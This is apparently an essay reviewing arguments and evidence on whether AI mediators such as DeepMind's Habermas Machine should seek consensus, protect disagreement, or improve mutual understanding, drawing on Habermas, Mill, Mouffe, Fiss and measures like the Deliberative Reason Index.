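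In each dialogue, participants answered questions anonymously and voted on one another's answers. Software selected answers that people on different sides supported, for instance by scoring each answer by its approval in the group that liked it least. Models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series condensed these answers into a few statements, and reviewers from all sides checked the wording. Everyone then voted on the final text, with no AI involved in the count. This kind of drafting can take months in politically sensitive talks, but here it took a few hours.

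The joint dialogue produced five demands of world leaders, each with at least 90% support in every group, and five messages to people in the region, with at least 84%. The participants ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first among the demands. The Alliance could use the demands in its briefings to governments, so the agreement gave people a joint position to argue from, even though they had no power to impose anything.

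One of the more useful agreements came from a conversation between Israeli and Palestinian organisers. Israeli participants had said that they would not accept anyone justifying the attack of October 7th, and some organisers worried that this would rule out discussing why the attack happened. The organisers agreed that people could explain the attack's causes but not call it morally right. This made later talks easier without requiring anyone to accept a particular explanation.

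Konya and colleagues present the project as a case study, and it had no comparison group. The participants had volunteered and already worked for peace, so the process may have found agreement that already existed, and it didn't test whether anyone's position changed. The researchers, who include one of the Habermas Machine's designers, also published only selected results and no separate figures for each side, partly to avoid inflaming divisions. They acknowledge that searching for support across groups favours bland statements. "Recognize both sides' trauma" commits a government to very little, while the call to end the occupation and settlement expansion would require much more. That call had the lowest minimum support of the ten, although 84% is still remarkable during a war.

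### Agreement and legitimacy

A law binds even the people who opposed it, unlike a settlement over a deposit, which binds only the two people who accepted it. Opponents of a law may fairly ask why they should obey it. Habermas and the American political philosopher Joshua Cohen think that a decision gets its authority from reasons that the people bound by it could accept, and not just from a count of votes.

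*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes Habermas's view that a norm is valid if everyone affected could agree to it as a participant in rational discussion. The discussion must not exclude anyone "capable of making a relevant contribution", as Tessler and colleagues quote him. Everyone must have an equal chance to speak, and nobody may use threats or pressure. *In Defence of Moral Pluralism and Compromise in Health Care Networks* adds that participants must be honest and willing to change their beliefs. On this view, proper discussion makes an answer right rather than uncovering one that was already right.

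The argument depends entirely on these conditions, because an agreement gives a decision no authority if people reach it after being lied to or without those it affects. The conditions are also hard to meet. Everyone in DeepMind's trials was an adult, so a group of five could unanimously endorse a statement on lowering the voting age to 16 without hearing from anyone aged 16 or 17. That would fail the first condition, however well the mediator drafted the statement.

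Cohen's account is similar to this one. Citizens deliberate as free equals, bound only by the results and ground rules of their deliberation, and they have to give reasons for what they propose. Cohen also explicitly asks them to look for reasons that would persuade everyone committed to acting on the result. If they can't find any, they vote. The search still matters, because a supporter of votes at 16 who has looked for reasons an opponent could accept will probably make a different proposal from one who only needed a majority. Cohen therefore supports the case for agreement more directly than Habermas does. But he expects the citizens themselves to aim at consensus, and to do it by giving one another reasons.

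### The objection from Habermas's own theory

Some scholars think the designers of the Habermas Machine misread Habermas. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" would produce. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that Habermas treats consensus as a precondition of discussion rather than its goal. Palomo Hernández makes much the same argument at greater length.

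Agreement is a precondition in the sense that anyone who argues in good faith presupposes it is possible. Offering an opponent of votes at 16 a reason to support them makes sense only if the opponent might come to accept it. A supporter who thought that impossible would have to threaten, bribe or outvote the opponent instead. Habermas calls good-faith argument communicative action, as opposed to strategic action, in which people try to impose a position. It doesn't follow that a good discussion will end in agreement, or that more agreement means a better discussion. Palomo Hernández points out that Habermas calls consensus "unattainable" and expects every decision to stay open to challenge.

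If that reading is right, a system that maximises endorsement is optimising for a sign of good reasoning rather than good reasoning itself. A teacher hopes that students will get high marks, but an easier exam would raise the marks without teaching anyone anything. Similarly, a mediator could raise agreement by giving people better reasons, writing more vaguely, or making dissent feel awkward, and no one could tell which it had done by measuring agreement alone.

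Palomo Hernández goes too far in claiming that the machine's design rules out ending without agreement and leaves no room for further debate about the result. Participants rank the drafts and one wins, even if nobody likes it much, but a draft can win without the group agreeing on it. Participants also rated how far they endorsed each statement, and could rate it as low as they liked. The designers describe the output as a proposal that people may reject.

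The other half of the objection is that participants write and rank in private, so nobody has to answer anyone else. Palomo Hernández argues that if a person changes sides, no exchange of arguments with their peers can explain it. Reber, in *AI and Deliberation. Moving from Sophisticated Polling to the Order of Discourse*, likewise finds that such systems resemble sophisticated surveys more than deliberation. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the mediator can't serve as the missing discussion partner, because a chatbot adapts to what people write but doesn't reconsider its own commitments as Habermas's theory requires of a speaker.

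This is a serious problem for the legitimacy argument but doesn't completely refute it. Privacy serves some of Habermas's conditions well, because nobody can shout down a nervous participant and people may be more honest when their neighbours aren't watching. Participants can also exchange reasons to some extent, since the group statement can include a supporter's argument for an opponent to read and criticise. But the opponent can't reply to the person who made the argument and hear that person answer.

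One experiment suggests that people can try to win agreement and still consider others' reasons. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 American students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring domestic workers first. Software predicted how each of 90 people, interviewed beforehand, would react to a draft, and the students whose policies won the most predicted support earned $50. Some students saw only how support was distributed, while others could also hear recordings of the interviewees explaining their experiences and views. Those with access to the recordings reported understanding other perspectives better, and their policies acknowledged more of them. Both groups were trying to maximize the same score, so the difference came from access to the interviewees' reasons. The sample was small, and the gain in understanding was self-reported.

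The objection is much weaker in private disputes. The tenant and landlord aren't making law for anyone else, and they don't need a shared justification for the terms. Habermas also accepts bargaining where people's interests really conflict, as long as the conditions are fair to both sides.

### Does "settled disagreement" answer it?

The designers anticipated some of this criticism. In their 2024 paper, Tessler and colleagues ask whether agreement is desirable at all. They answer with "settled disagreement", which people can endorse without sharing every view in it. In their follow-up, they describe this as "common ground", a term from linguistics for what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A group could accept as common ground a note of where its members differ, and leave the decision to a vote.

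This answers the charge that a joint text must hide differences. It also brings the designers closer to their critics, since Habermas would not object to people recording a disagreement accurately and leaving it unresolved. But it doesn't address the lack of direct exchange. The designers concede that private mediation may do little for trust and empathy, and they leave open whether a good proposal, or people's lasting acceptance of it, depends on that trust and empathy.

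The reply is also more convincing about what such a system could do than about what this one did. The follow-up describes the trial statements as having the form "We believe ABC", and presents a record of where the group disagrees as another possible form. The training gave no separate reward for recording a disagreement accurately, so an accurate account of a dispute would be chosen only if people preferred it to one that smoothed the dispute over. They might well prefer it, since the revised statements gave more weight to minorities and were also more popular, but the trials didn't compare the two forms.

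The designers' measure of success doesn't fit the reply either. If all five people sign a text that sets out their disagreement fairly and nobody's position changes, the session has succeeded completely by the standard of settled disagreement, yet the group agreement index stays the same. A rise in the index would then need its own justification, based on why people changed their positions.

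## The case for protecting disagreement

Suppose all five people in the voting-age group end up supporting votes at 16, and the two former opponents changed sides because they heard better arguments. Nobody in the group now has much reason to ask whether the case for 16 would also justify 14. If Parliament reopens the question in ten years, the five may remember their conclusion but not the reasons for it. People who want AI mediators to protect disagreement worry about losses like these, which no measure of agreement would detect. They also worry that a settlement can leave the weaker side with less than it had a right to.

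### Opinions that nobody attacks

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the best-known argument of this kind in *On Liberty* (1859). Even if an accepted opinion is completely true, Mill wrote, most people will hold it "in the manner of a prejudice", with little grasp of the reasons for it, unless others earnestly contest it. Mill grants that the opinion is true, so proving that a group got the right answer doesn't rebut his argument.

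The psychology behind it is plausible. In *The consensus paradox*, Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer (2014) point out that people remember an argument by spending time on it, for instance by thinking up objections, and have more reason to do so when someone disagrees with them. Participants in the Habermas Machine do some of this work when they criticise a draft, but they never have to defend an opinion against another member.

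Mill's argument is for hearing opposing views, though, and people can keep hearing them after they agree. In *On Liberty*, he welcomes the growth of settled truths, but wants teachers to find a substitute for the debates that die out as a result. An AI mediator could easily provide one. Once the five had endorsed votes at 16, it could write the best case for 18 and ask each of them to answer it. Mill might not have been satisfied, because he also thought that people should hear opposing arguments from those who really believe them. It's easy to dismiss a devil's advocate, and perhaps easier to dismiss a machine that will argue for anything on request. A mediator that passed on the objections of real opponents from other groups would come closer to what Mill wanted.

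### The consensus paradox

The political scientists Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer develop Mill's point into a problem for deliberative democracy. Its theorists hold that people reason better together when they differ, because each has to answer the others. Many of them also hold that people should discuss with the aim of agreeing. A group that reaches agreement therefore loses the differences that made its discussion worthwhile. This does harm when the question comes up again, as it often does, because new evidence appears and because immigrants and younger generations come under rules they had no part in making. The group then has to think again in worse conditions than the first time.

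The two suggest that people who agree stop looking for new arguments, forget the ones they had and become afraid to dissent. They illustrate the fear of dissent with Solomon Asch's experiments from around 1950, in which people gave wrong answers to very easy questions after everyone else in the room had done so. They also cite research on the "spiral of silence", which partially supports the idea that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet. Their silence makes the minority look smaller than it is, and more of its members then stop speaking.

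From this they derive a weak and a strong hypothesis. The weak one is that the closer a group comes to full agreement, the less its later discussions will improve on the reasons it already has. The strong one is that its reasoning will get worse. The damage could also spread to other questions. If every party had accepted votes at 16 on the ground that people of that age have adult judgement, and nobody had questioned this since, MPs would be badly prepared to debate whether courts should sentence 16-year-olds as adults.

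Wojciechowska (2019), in *Completely Theorized Agreements. A Different Reading of the Consensus Paradox Hypotheses*, replies that even full agreement need not have these effects. Full agreement here means agreeing on which values matter, which actions would serve those values and what to do. In one of Wojciechowska's examples, a university's managers and academics agree to rent a spare room to a charity, but their agreement is only partial because their reasons differ. The managers want the money, and the academics think a charity next door might help their research have an impact.

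In a second example, the members of a laboratory team agree completely that a new drug works, but the drug then fails in a trial. The team repeats its experiments and either withdraws its conclusion or stands by it. Its earlier unanimity doesn't prevent it from getting the answer right. Wojciechowska says that reaching the correct conclusion is what matters, even if the members have forgotten some of their arguments. Partial agreement may be more worrying, because it can mean that people ran out of time or were under pressure to produce something.

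The reply works best where events can show a group that it is wrong. A failed trial forces the team to look again, but no trial could disprove the belief that it is fair to let 16-year-olds vote. Wojciechowska limits the argument to groups looking for a correct answer, and says that it doesn't refute the hypotheses, which are claims about what happens in practice. Agreement doesn't have to make later discussion worse, but it could still usually do so. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer (2017), in *Assessing the epistemic quality of democratic decision-making*, had already given a reason to care about arguments as well as answers. A group with no good reasons can be right only by luck, and nobody would have grounds to trust its next decision.

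Nobody appears to have tested the paradox directly. A University of Oslo project set out to do so in parliaments, but its own account describes only methods, not results. The closest evidence comes from Jürg Steiner and colleagues, who scored parliamentary debates for quality and found that politicians gave better reasons on less polarised issues. This seems to count against the hypotheses, but Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer reply that those debates took place before a decision, and that members who aren't polarised may still disagree a good deal. They propose bringing small groups back for a second session, giving them new information, and comparing the written reasons from groups that had reached agreement and groups that hadn't. AI mediators would make this fairly easy, because they already collect people's opinions in writing.

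The paradox threatens some uses of AI mediators more than others. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer treat consensus as a matter of degree, from bare compromise to unanimity about reasons, and expect more damage the closer a group gets to unanimity. A bargain between a tenant and a landlord is at the safe end. So is a group statement signed by five people who haven't changed their minds, as often happened in DeepMind's trials, because they still have different reasons to bring to the next discussion. Fear of dissent is the exception, because it depends on what people think the others believe. A confident "we believe" could discourage someone from objecting later even if all five had private doubts.

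### Conflicts that discussion can't end

In both Mill's argument and the paper on the paradox, disagreement is valuable because it improves people's reasoning. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe instead values it because she thinks no amount of reasoning can remove it. Her view is a form of agonism, from the Greek word for a contest. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, Mouffe (2000) argues that citizens of a democracy can share a commitment to liberty and equality and still disagree about what these require, and that discussion can't resolve this. Mouffe thinks that when people do change sides, it is more like a religious conversion than like losing an argument.

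On this account, democracy should turn enemies, whom people want to destroy, into adversaries, whose ideas they fight but whose right to defend those ideas they accept. Mouffe also argues that every consensus rests on power and excludes someone. Whoever ends a discussion rules out the remaining options, and should take responsibility for doing so instead of claiming that reason required it. If the voting-age group's statement begins "We believe that young people deserve a say", a reader can't tell that two of the five members wanted to keep the age at 18. If the statement included the three-to-two vote, their opposition would stay on record, and anyone who agreed with them would know that they had allies.

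Wichers (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some human values conflict permanently. More liberty can mean less equality, and justice can rule out mercy. If so, no decision can satisfy all of them, and democracies need ways for the losers to keep their standing and try again. Wichers mentions opposition rights, judicial review and second chambers. The peers who tabled amendments to keep the voting age at 18 were using one of these.

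Mouffe also predicts that too much emphasis on consensus will make people lose interest in politics, or push them into conflicts over identity that are harder to manage. She points to disaffected voters and the rise of far-right parties in Europe around 2000. Those trends had many possible causes, so they are weak evidence for her prediction.

Mouffe's critics can answer that most political disputes aren't this deep. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer think opponents of consensus often exaggerate, and that cultural differences rarely come down to irreconcilable values. The voting-age dispute, for example, is partly about facts, and 17 is a possible compromise. Mouffe accepts compromises, though only as pauses in a continuing struggle. In her account, people must also agree on a good deal, including each other's right to argue, before they can be adversaries. She calls this a "conflictual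 consensus". Knops (2012), in *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*, tries to reconcile her view with the deliberative one. It seems that even a strict agonist could let a mediator seek agreement on the rules of the contest.

Another answer is that different institutions can do different jobs. *Deliberation after Consensus* (Friberg-Fernros, Karlsson Schaffer and Holst, 2019) describes a "systems approach" that judges deliberation across a whole democracy. On this approach, protests can sometimes do as much good as reasoned discussion by bringing in people and information that the discussion left out. A citizens' assembly could then look for agreement while parties and campaign groups keep arguing about the same issue elsewhere. This works only if the assembly's statement doesn't become a reason to ignore the campaigners.

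### AI and the value of friction

A Japanese party showed how AI can help people disagree. Before the lower house election in early 2026, Team Mirai ran a chatbot that explained its policies and asked voters what they cared about. It received more than 38,000 questions and over 6,000 suggestions. Other parties were promising to cut the consumption tax, but a substantial minority of voters feared for the social programmes it funds. Team Mirai sided with them and won 11 seats with almost 7% of the vote. Wichers, who describes the case, contrasts it with DeepMind's Habermas Machine, whose designers made agreement the goal before anyone took part. Team Mirai used what it heard to take a side, and voters could reject it for doing so.

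The criticism is fair, but it applies to every mediator. Wichers writes that "to optimize is to choose." A system that looked for the sharpest disagreements would also reflect a choice, because someone would have to decide which minorities were large enough or serious enough to appear. Team Mirai's chatbot had limits too, since its published code included a list of blocked words. The argument shows that the people affected should be able to see and challenge a mediator's aim, but not that protecting disagreement is the right aim.

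Wichers also claims that the Habermas Machine treats a failure to agree as a failure of the process, which overstates the case much as Palomo Hernández does. The essay's distinction between tools that contribute to political conflict and tools that replace it is more useful. The machine could be either. If a council received its statement as one piece of evidence, councillors would still have to decide and answer to voters, but if they announced that residents had already agreed, the statement would replace the argument. As Wichers notes, Sætra argues in Communications of the ACM that people who think of AI-written statements as neutral may be less inclined to criticise them, which is a reason to expect the second use.

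Disagreement can also disappear between a discussion and its published result without an AI mediator. At the European Commission's 2023 citizens' panels, facilitation teams summarised what small groups said and sorted it into a database that recorded both agreements and conflicts. The organisers then combined the groups' proposals into one list for the whole panel to vote on. If two groups had wanted opposite things and the combined proposal blurred the difference, the panel could not have voted on that difference. AI could do this sorting faster, but the same problem would be harder to notice.

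One of these panels, on studying and training abroad, used the image generator DALL-E to create faces for imaginary people whom the policy was meant to help. Several of the faces were of women of colour, who were mostly absent from the panels. Participants could sympathise with an invented person, but that person couldn't tell them they were wrong. Some critics conclude that reformers should spend less effort on improving panels and more on trade unions, parties and social movements, which give people without much power a way to fight for their interests. *AI and Democratic Publics* similarly argues that research on AI and democracy puts too much emphasis on deliberation and on choosing participants by lot. But movements take time to form, and a council may want residents' views on social care by next month.

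Several writers want to protect what they call "friction". Gao (2026), in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, calls it a pillar of democracy because it slows governments down and makes people deliberate. In *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* (2026), DemocracyNext warns that too much automation could remove the "productive friction" from citizens' assemblies. It argues that people learn to handle disagreement by practising, much as they build a muscle. If a machine always writes the compromise, they may get a better text now but become worse at reaching compromises without help.

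The words "selective" and "productive", which Gao and DemocracyNext use, matter because not all difficulty is useful. Someone who wants to change the voting age may learn something from the effort of arguing with a person who wants to keep it at 18, whereas patients learned nothing from waiting 20 years for a better way to allocate kidneys. An AI mediator could remove that kind of delay and leave the arguing to people, for example by translating and taking notes while the members talk to one another.

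### A landlord who breaks the law

Suppose a landlord leaves a flat without heating all winter, and the law entitles the tenant to £1,200 of the rent back. The landlord offers nothing. A mediator who splits the difference will propose £600, and if the landlord first makes up a £300 claim against the tenant, the midpoint falls to £450. In the deposit dispute, neither side could prove when the carpet was stained, so neither gave up a clear right by compromising. Here the tenant is owed the full £1,200, and a £600 settlement would let the landlord keep half of it despite having broken the law.

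The tenant may still accept. In *Against Settlement*, Fiss (1984) argues that settlements reflect what each side can afford as well as what a court would decide. Poorer people may settle for too little because they can't pay for a case, need the money soon or lack the information to predict the result. These effects add up quickly, as in this example, where the tenant has a 90% chance of winning and each row adds a disadvantage to the row before.

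| The tenant's situation | What going to court seems worth |
|---|---|
| Knows the odds, can wait and has no costs | 0.9 × £1,200 = £1,080 |
| Must pay £400 in costs and can't get it back | £1,080 − £400 = £680 |
| Also needs money now, so that £1 in a year is worth 75p today | 0.75 × £1,080 − £400 = £410 |
| Also thinks the chance of winning is only 50% | 0.75 × £600 − £400 = £50 |

In the last row, an offer of £100 looks generous. If a mediator got the landlord up to £600, the tenant would be grateful and both parties might give the session the highest rating. Supporters of mediation tend to compare the settlement with what this tenant expected from a court, which makes it a gain of £550. Fiss compares it with what the law requires, which makes it a loss of £600.

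An AI mediator could easily make this worse. Because Adri does no legal analysis, it might settle the case without the tenant ever learning about the £1,200. Fiss concedes that money also helps people win in court, but a judge can at least ask questions and call witnesses to make up for a weak presentation, whereas in bargaining the difference in wealth is accepted as part of the process.

Other people may lose too. If ten tenants in the building each settle for £600, the landlord saves £6,000 and no court orders anyone to repair the boiler. Fiss thinks courts exist to interpret and enforce the law as well as to end quarrels, and they can't interpret or enforce it in cases that never reach them. A settlement also leaves no findings of fact, so if the heating fails again next winter, the tenant will have to prove everything from the beginning. In a much larger example from Fiss, an agreed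 order governed the American meatpacking industry for almost half a century. When a judge considered changing it in 1960, he had to reconstruct what the danger had been in 1920.

Fiss also asks who can consent for a group. Prison inmates and members of an ethnic minority have no procedure for choosing someone to settle on their behalf. Group statements on public questions have the same problem. Two hundred people in a virtual assembly can agree on a text about asylum, but their agreement doesn't bind asylum seekers.

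The anthropologist Laura Nader takes the criticism beyond courts. She studied a Zapotec mountain village in Mexico and argued that colonial authorities and missionaries had spread the ideal of harmony partly to control people. She made a similar argument about the American movement for alternatives to litigation, which from the 1970s encouraged people to treat their complaints as relationship problems even when they might have had legal rights. A mediator who tells the tenant that "both of you are feeling frustrated" may be encouraging the same thing without meaning to. But people with little power can also have good reasons to prefer a settlement. Nader found that the villagers used harmony for their own purposes, since settling disputes among themselves helped keep the state out of their affairs.

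Many lawyers think Fiss went too far. In *The Public Value of Settlement*, Issacharoff raises the case of two motorists in a minor collision, whom nobody wants to see spend years in court. *Three Things To Be Against* (2010) describes an opposite extreme, the "ADR evangelists", who think settlement is almost always good (ADR stands for alternative dispute resolution). Fiss doesn't want to force anyone to sue, and objects mainly to treating settlement as better in general. A tenant who would never go to court over £1,200 may get nothing if they reject an unfair settlement of £600.

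A mediator can remove some of the unfairness by telling both sides what the law provides before they bargain. If the tenant learns that the chance of winning is 90%, the value of going to court rises from £50 to £410, and the landlord has to offer more. In *When Silence Isn’t a Choice* (2025), Bachar proposes a check for civil settlements modelled on the questions that American judges ask before they accept a guilty plea. It would confirm that people understand what they are giving up and are agreeing freely. An AI mediator could run such a check in every case at little cost. It could also send cases with a clear breach of the law to a court or a housing regulator, but a company that sells settlements would have little reason to build that in.

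These arguments are compatible with ending the dispute. Fiss wants a judge to end it by deciding who is right. Endless discussion about the boiler would benefit the landlord.

### Decisions and lasting hostility

The landlord's case points to a problem with protecting disagreement in general. Friction and visible conflict may improve the terms on which people decide, but groups still have to reach a decision and act. Where a parliament or a court has authority, people can go on disagreeing after it decides, and Mouffe's adversaries can start campaigning for the next vote. Neighbours with a shared drive have no parliament to decide for them. *Democratic Self-Determination and the Intentional Building of Consensus* argues that even a democracy needs some consensus before its citizens can be said to govern themselves collectively.

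Disagreement can also silence people when it turns hostile. The spiral of silence can occur whenever people believe they are outnumbered and fear the consequences of speaking, and angry opponents can cause that fear more easily than a polite group statement can. A teenager who expects abuse for supporting votes at 16 will probably stay out of the debate, which may then be lively but unrepresentative. The social psychologist Namkje Koudenburg notes that researchers have linked polarization with distrust, tension and social conflict. These are associations, so distrust may cause polarization as well as result from it.

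Most defenders of disagreement would accept this. Mouffe says that politics consists partly in taming hostility, and the politics she defends needs adversaries who aren't too frightened to speak. A mediator designed to protect minority views would therefore have to reduce affective polarization, or at least its effects, without trying to change people's positions. One way is to let people write in private, as the Habermas Machine does. Soothing words may not be enough. The University of Bergen's *Politicians fuel conflicts but fail to quell them* describes a Norwegian study in which politicians' attacks on one another made the public see more political conflict, and conciliatory statements didn't reverse the effect. If the same is true in small groups, a mediator would do more good by asking someone to rephrase an insult before the others read it than by calling for calm afterwards.

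## The case for better understanding without agreement as the goal

A mediator who gets someone to rephrase an insult has made a discussion fairer without changing anyone's position. People who take the third view of AI mediators want them to do this sort of work throughout. They think the mediator should help people see what they disagree about and why, and give each of them a fair hearing, whether or not they end up agreeing. If the voting-age group still splits three to two at the end of its session, but each member can now explain why the others think as they do, they would say the session went well.

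### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, argue that people who disagree about the answer can still reach a useful "meta-consensus", meaning agreement on what the dispute is about and which reasons and options count.

Dryzek and Niemeyer's main example is the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through World Heritage rainforest in far north Queensland, Australia. It supposedly serves an isolated community, but most of its users are tourists. In 2000, a citizens' jury of 12 people spent four days considering whether to seal the road with bitumen, cover it with gravel, stabilise its steep slopes, leave it alone or close it. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe three positions.

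| Position | What matters most | Belief about the road | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The community's needs | It helps the community | Keep it |
| Preservationists | The environment | It harms the environment | Close it |
| Optimists | The environment, though the community matters too | It helps the environment, for instance because tourists come to care about the forest | Keep it |

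Preservationists and Optimists have the same priority, but they want opposite outcomes because they disagree about a fact. Pragmatists want the same outcome as Optimists, for different reasons. A mediator that counted only who wanted to keep the road would miss the shared priority, the factual disagreement, and the difference in reasons.

Meta-consensus comes in three kinds, one for each of the last three columns:

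- **Normative meta-consensus** means accepting that other people's values are legitimate, even if you rank them differently. No juror was hostile to the community or the environment, but many at first thought that one could gain only if the other lost. Fewer thought so by the end.
- **Epistemic meta-consensus** means accepting that other people's factual beliefs are credible and relevant. A Preservationist doesn't have to believe that tourism protects the forest, only that a reasonable person could believe it and that it bears on the decision.
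- **Preference meta-consensus** means agreeing on which options are acceptable and how they relate to one another. The jurors came to take seriously the claim that any open road would bring more development, and agreed that the real choice was between closing the track and everything else.

The track jurors did not disagree deeply, but a group in Colorado did. A mediator there worked with 60 to 70 people who were advising the state government on HIV and AIDS, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The activists saw AIDS as a public health issue and the Christians saw it as a moral one. Neither side persuaded the other, but they signed a statement that prevention methods should suit communities with "a range of moral perspectives". They recommended moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material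 for the gay community, which the Christians disliked. Later, when a discussion of whether being gay was a lifestyle choice threatened to turn into an angry argument, the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

Dryzek and Niemeyer think the recommendations were possible because the two sides recognised each other's values. They may be right, but a package with one concession to each side also looks like an ordinary bargain, and one case isn't enough to tell which it was.

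### Arguing so as to leave less in dispute

In *The purpose of deliberative democracy, part 4*, the American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson ask citizens to practise an "economy of moral disagreement". When people defend a policy on moral grounds, they should look for the justification that rejects as little as possible of their opponents' position.

A juror who wants to close the Bloomfield Track could say that nobody should live in a rainforest and that those who do can put up with the consequences. Or the juror could say that soil from the track is damaging the coral reefs below, and that the community should get help with transport once the track closes. Both arguments support closure, but a juror who makes the second accepts that the community's needs matter and gives the two sides something to work on together. *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, a chapter setting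 out the same theory, gives the larger example of people who disagreed about invading Iraq in 2003 but could still cooperate on rebuilding it.

An AI mediator could easily show the juror which claims the case for closure doesn't need. But the milder argument that remains may not be the juror's real one. If the juror does think that nobody should live there, the milder argument hides part of the disagreement, and the community will be unprepared when it comes up again. A mediator that aims at understanding should therefore suggest the milder argument, but not substitute it without telling the juror.

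Gutmann and Thompson are also less neutral about agreement than Dryzek and Niemeyer. In a line from their book that the interviewer quotes in *An Interview with Amy Gutmann* (2001), they tell citizens to seek moral agreement when they can and maintain mutual respect when they can't.

### How human mediators see their job

Professional mediators have debated the same question for decades, mostly about private disputes. Three American professional bodies adopted the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators in 2005. The first standard is self-determination, which means the parties make free and informed choices about the process and the outcome. Mediators must not undermine it to raise their settlement rate. They must also be impartial, and withdraw if they can't be. A company that trains an AI mediator to maximise settlements would give it a motive that human mediators are supposed to resist.

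The standards allow very different styles. A facilitative mediator asks questions and organises the discussion but leaves proposals to the parties. An evaluative mediator tells them how strong their cases are and may suggest terms. Transformative mediation, which Robert A. Baruch Bush and Joseph Folger set out in *The Promise of Mediation* (1994), aims for empowerment and recognition rather than settlement. Empowerment means that the parties become more confident in making their own decisions, and recognition means that each becomes more able to take in the other's point of view. Any resulting settlement is welcome but incidental.

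In the earlier example, a landlord left a flat without heating, and the tenant doesn't know that the law provides for £1,200 back. A facilitative mediator would ask what each of them needs. A transformative one might help the tenant work out what to ask for and help the landlord understand what the winter was like. Only an evaluative mediator would be likely to mention that a court would probably award the £1,200. The tenant can't make an informed choice without knowing this, but the landlord may feel that a mediator who mentions it has taken the tenant's side, so self-determination and impartiality can conflict. Routinely telling both sides the law before they bargain would ease this conflict too.

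Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and 5 in the United Arab Emirates. Some of those who handled business disputes and small claims were more directive, partly because of their ties to courts, while those who handled divorces and workplace conflicts mostly facilitated. Many judged their success by how well people communicated rather than by whether the parties agreed. One described workplace disputes in which the parties "agree to disagree" and go back to work with nothing in writing.

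This shows that experienced practitioners can take understanding seriously as a goal. It's weaker evidence that they should, since mediators can't force anyone to settle and so have an obvious reason not to judge themselves by settlements. The researchers didn't interview the parties, some of whom may have been disappointed.

### The Deliberative Reason Index

Self-reports are weak evidence that a mediator has improved understanding. In a better test, each member of a group would write the case for the other side, and their opponents would then say whether they recognise it as their own.

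Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, offer a measure for the group as a whole, the Deliberative Reason Index. The idea behind it comes from Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*. If two people have thought an issue through together and share the same reasons, they should want similar things. If they want different things, they should have different reasons. The researchers calculate the index as follows:

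1. Each person sorts 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". The statements come from public debate and cover both values and factual beliefs. One about the track reads "The fate of the Bloomfield Track is of no concern to me."
2. Each person ranks a few policy options, such as the five for the track.
3. For every pair of people, the researchers calculate how similar their sorted statements are (c) and how similar their rankings of the options are (p). Both are correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.
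4. They plot each pair on a graph and measure its distance from the line on which c and p are equal. This distance is d = |c − p| / √2.
5. They combine the distances into a score for each person and then for the group. Smaller distances give a higher score, and a group whose answers look random scores about 0.
6. They repeat the survey after the discussion and compare the two scores.

Twelve jurors make 66 pairs. The four in this table are invented.

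| Pair of jurors | c | p | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share most considerations and rank the options alike | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Their considerations differ, and so do their rankings | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| They share most considerations but rank the options differently | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.92 |
| They rank the options alike for unrelated reasons | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.49 |

The first two pairs do equally well, although one pair agrees and the other doesn't. The third pair has a problem to resolve. Perhaps they have misunderstood each other, or one of them is following a party line. Many pairs on the Bloomfield Track jury started out like the third pair, which the researchers attribute to misleading claims by campaigners on both sides. The jury's index rose from −0.07 before deliberation to 0.49 afterwards.

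Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums, most of them made up of randomly selected citizens. It rose in 16, and taking part raised it by about 0.11 on average. In a Swedish study, it rose in both groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only filled in the surveys. The index rose most in forums that began with group building, in which participants got to know one another or worked out their own rules for the discussion. Group building made the most difference on complex issues. The Habermas Machine has no such stage because its users never meet.

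These results support the claim that ordinary people can reason well together, but they don't completely separate reasoning from agreement. When the Bloomfield jury began, no option was the first choice of more than four of the twelve jurors. When it finished, seven wanted to close the track. The jury's index and its level of agreement rose together. The Swedish forums are better evidence because the pairs who still disagreed also became more consistent.

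The index has two other weaknesses as a target for AI mediators. It penalises the fourth pair in the table, who want the same thing for unrelated reasons, though many useful coalitions are like this. Managers who want the rent and academics who want a charity next door can support the same decision. The index can also improve when dissenters leave. In one forum, the most committed climate sceptics left once they saw they wouldn't get their way, and the score of those who remained rose. Training a mediator to maximise the index would therefore reward it for letting dissenters leave.

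### A chatbot that asks questions

Researchers can also measure how people talk instead of the positions they reach. The Discourse Quality Index scores each contribution on criteria such as how well the speaker justifies a position and how respectfully they treat counterarguments. Revel and colleagues used it in an experiment on whether reflecting beforehand improves three-person discussions.

Some participants first talked with a chatbot for seven minutes. It asked them what they thought, which parts they knew and which they were assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then used a text chat to discuss one of three policy questions, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public.

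The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, so about 62% of chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had made no difference. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected unaided. Writing alone didn't measurably improve discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did. In groups without opposing views, the chatbot made no detectable difference.

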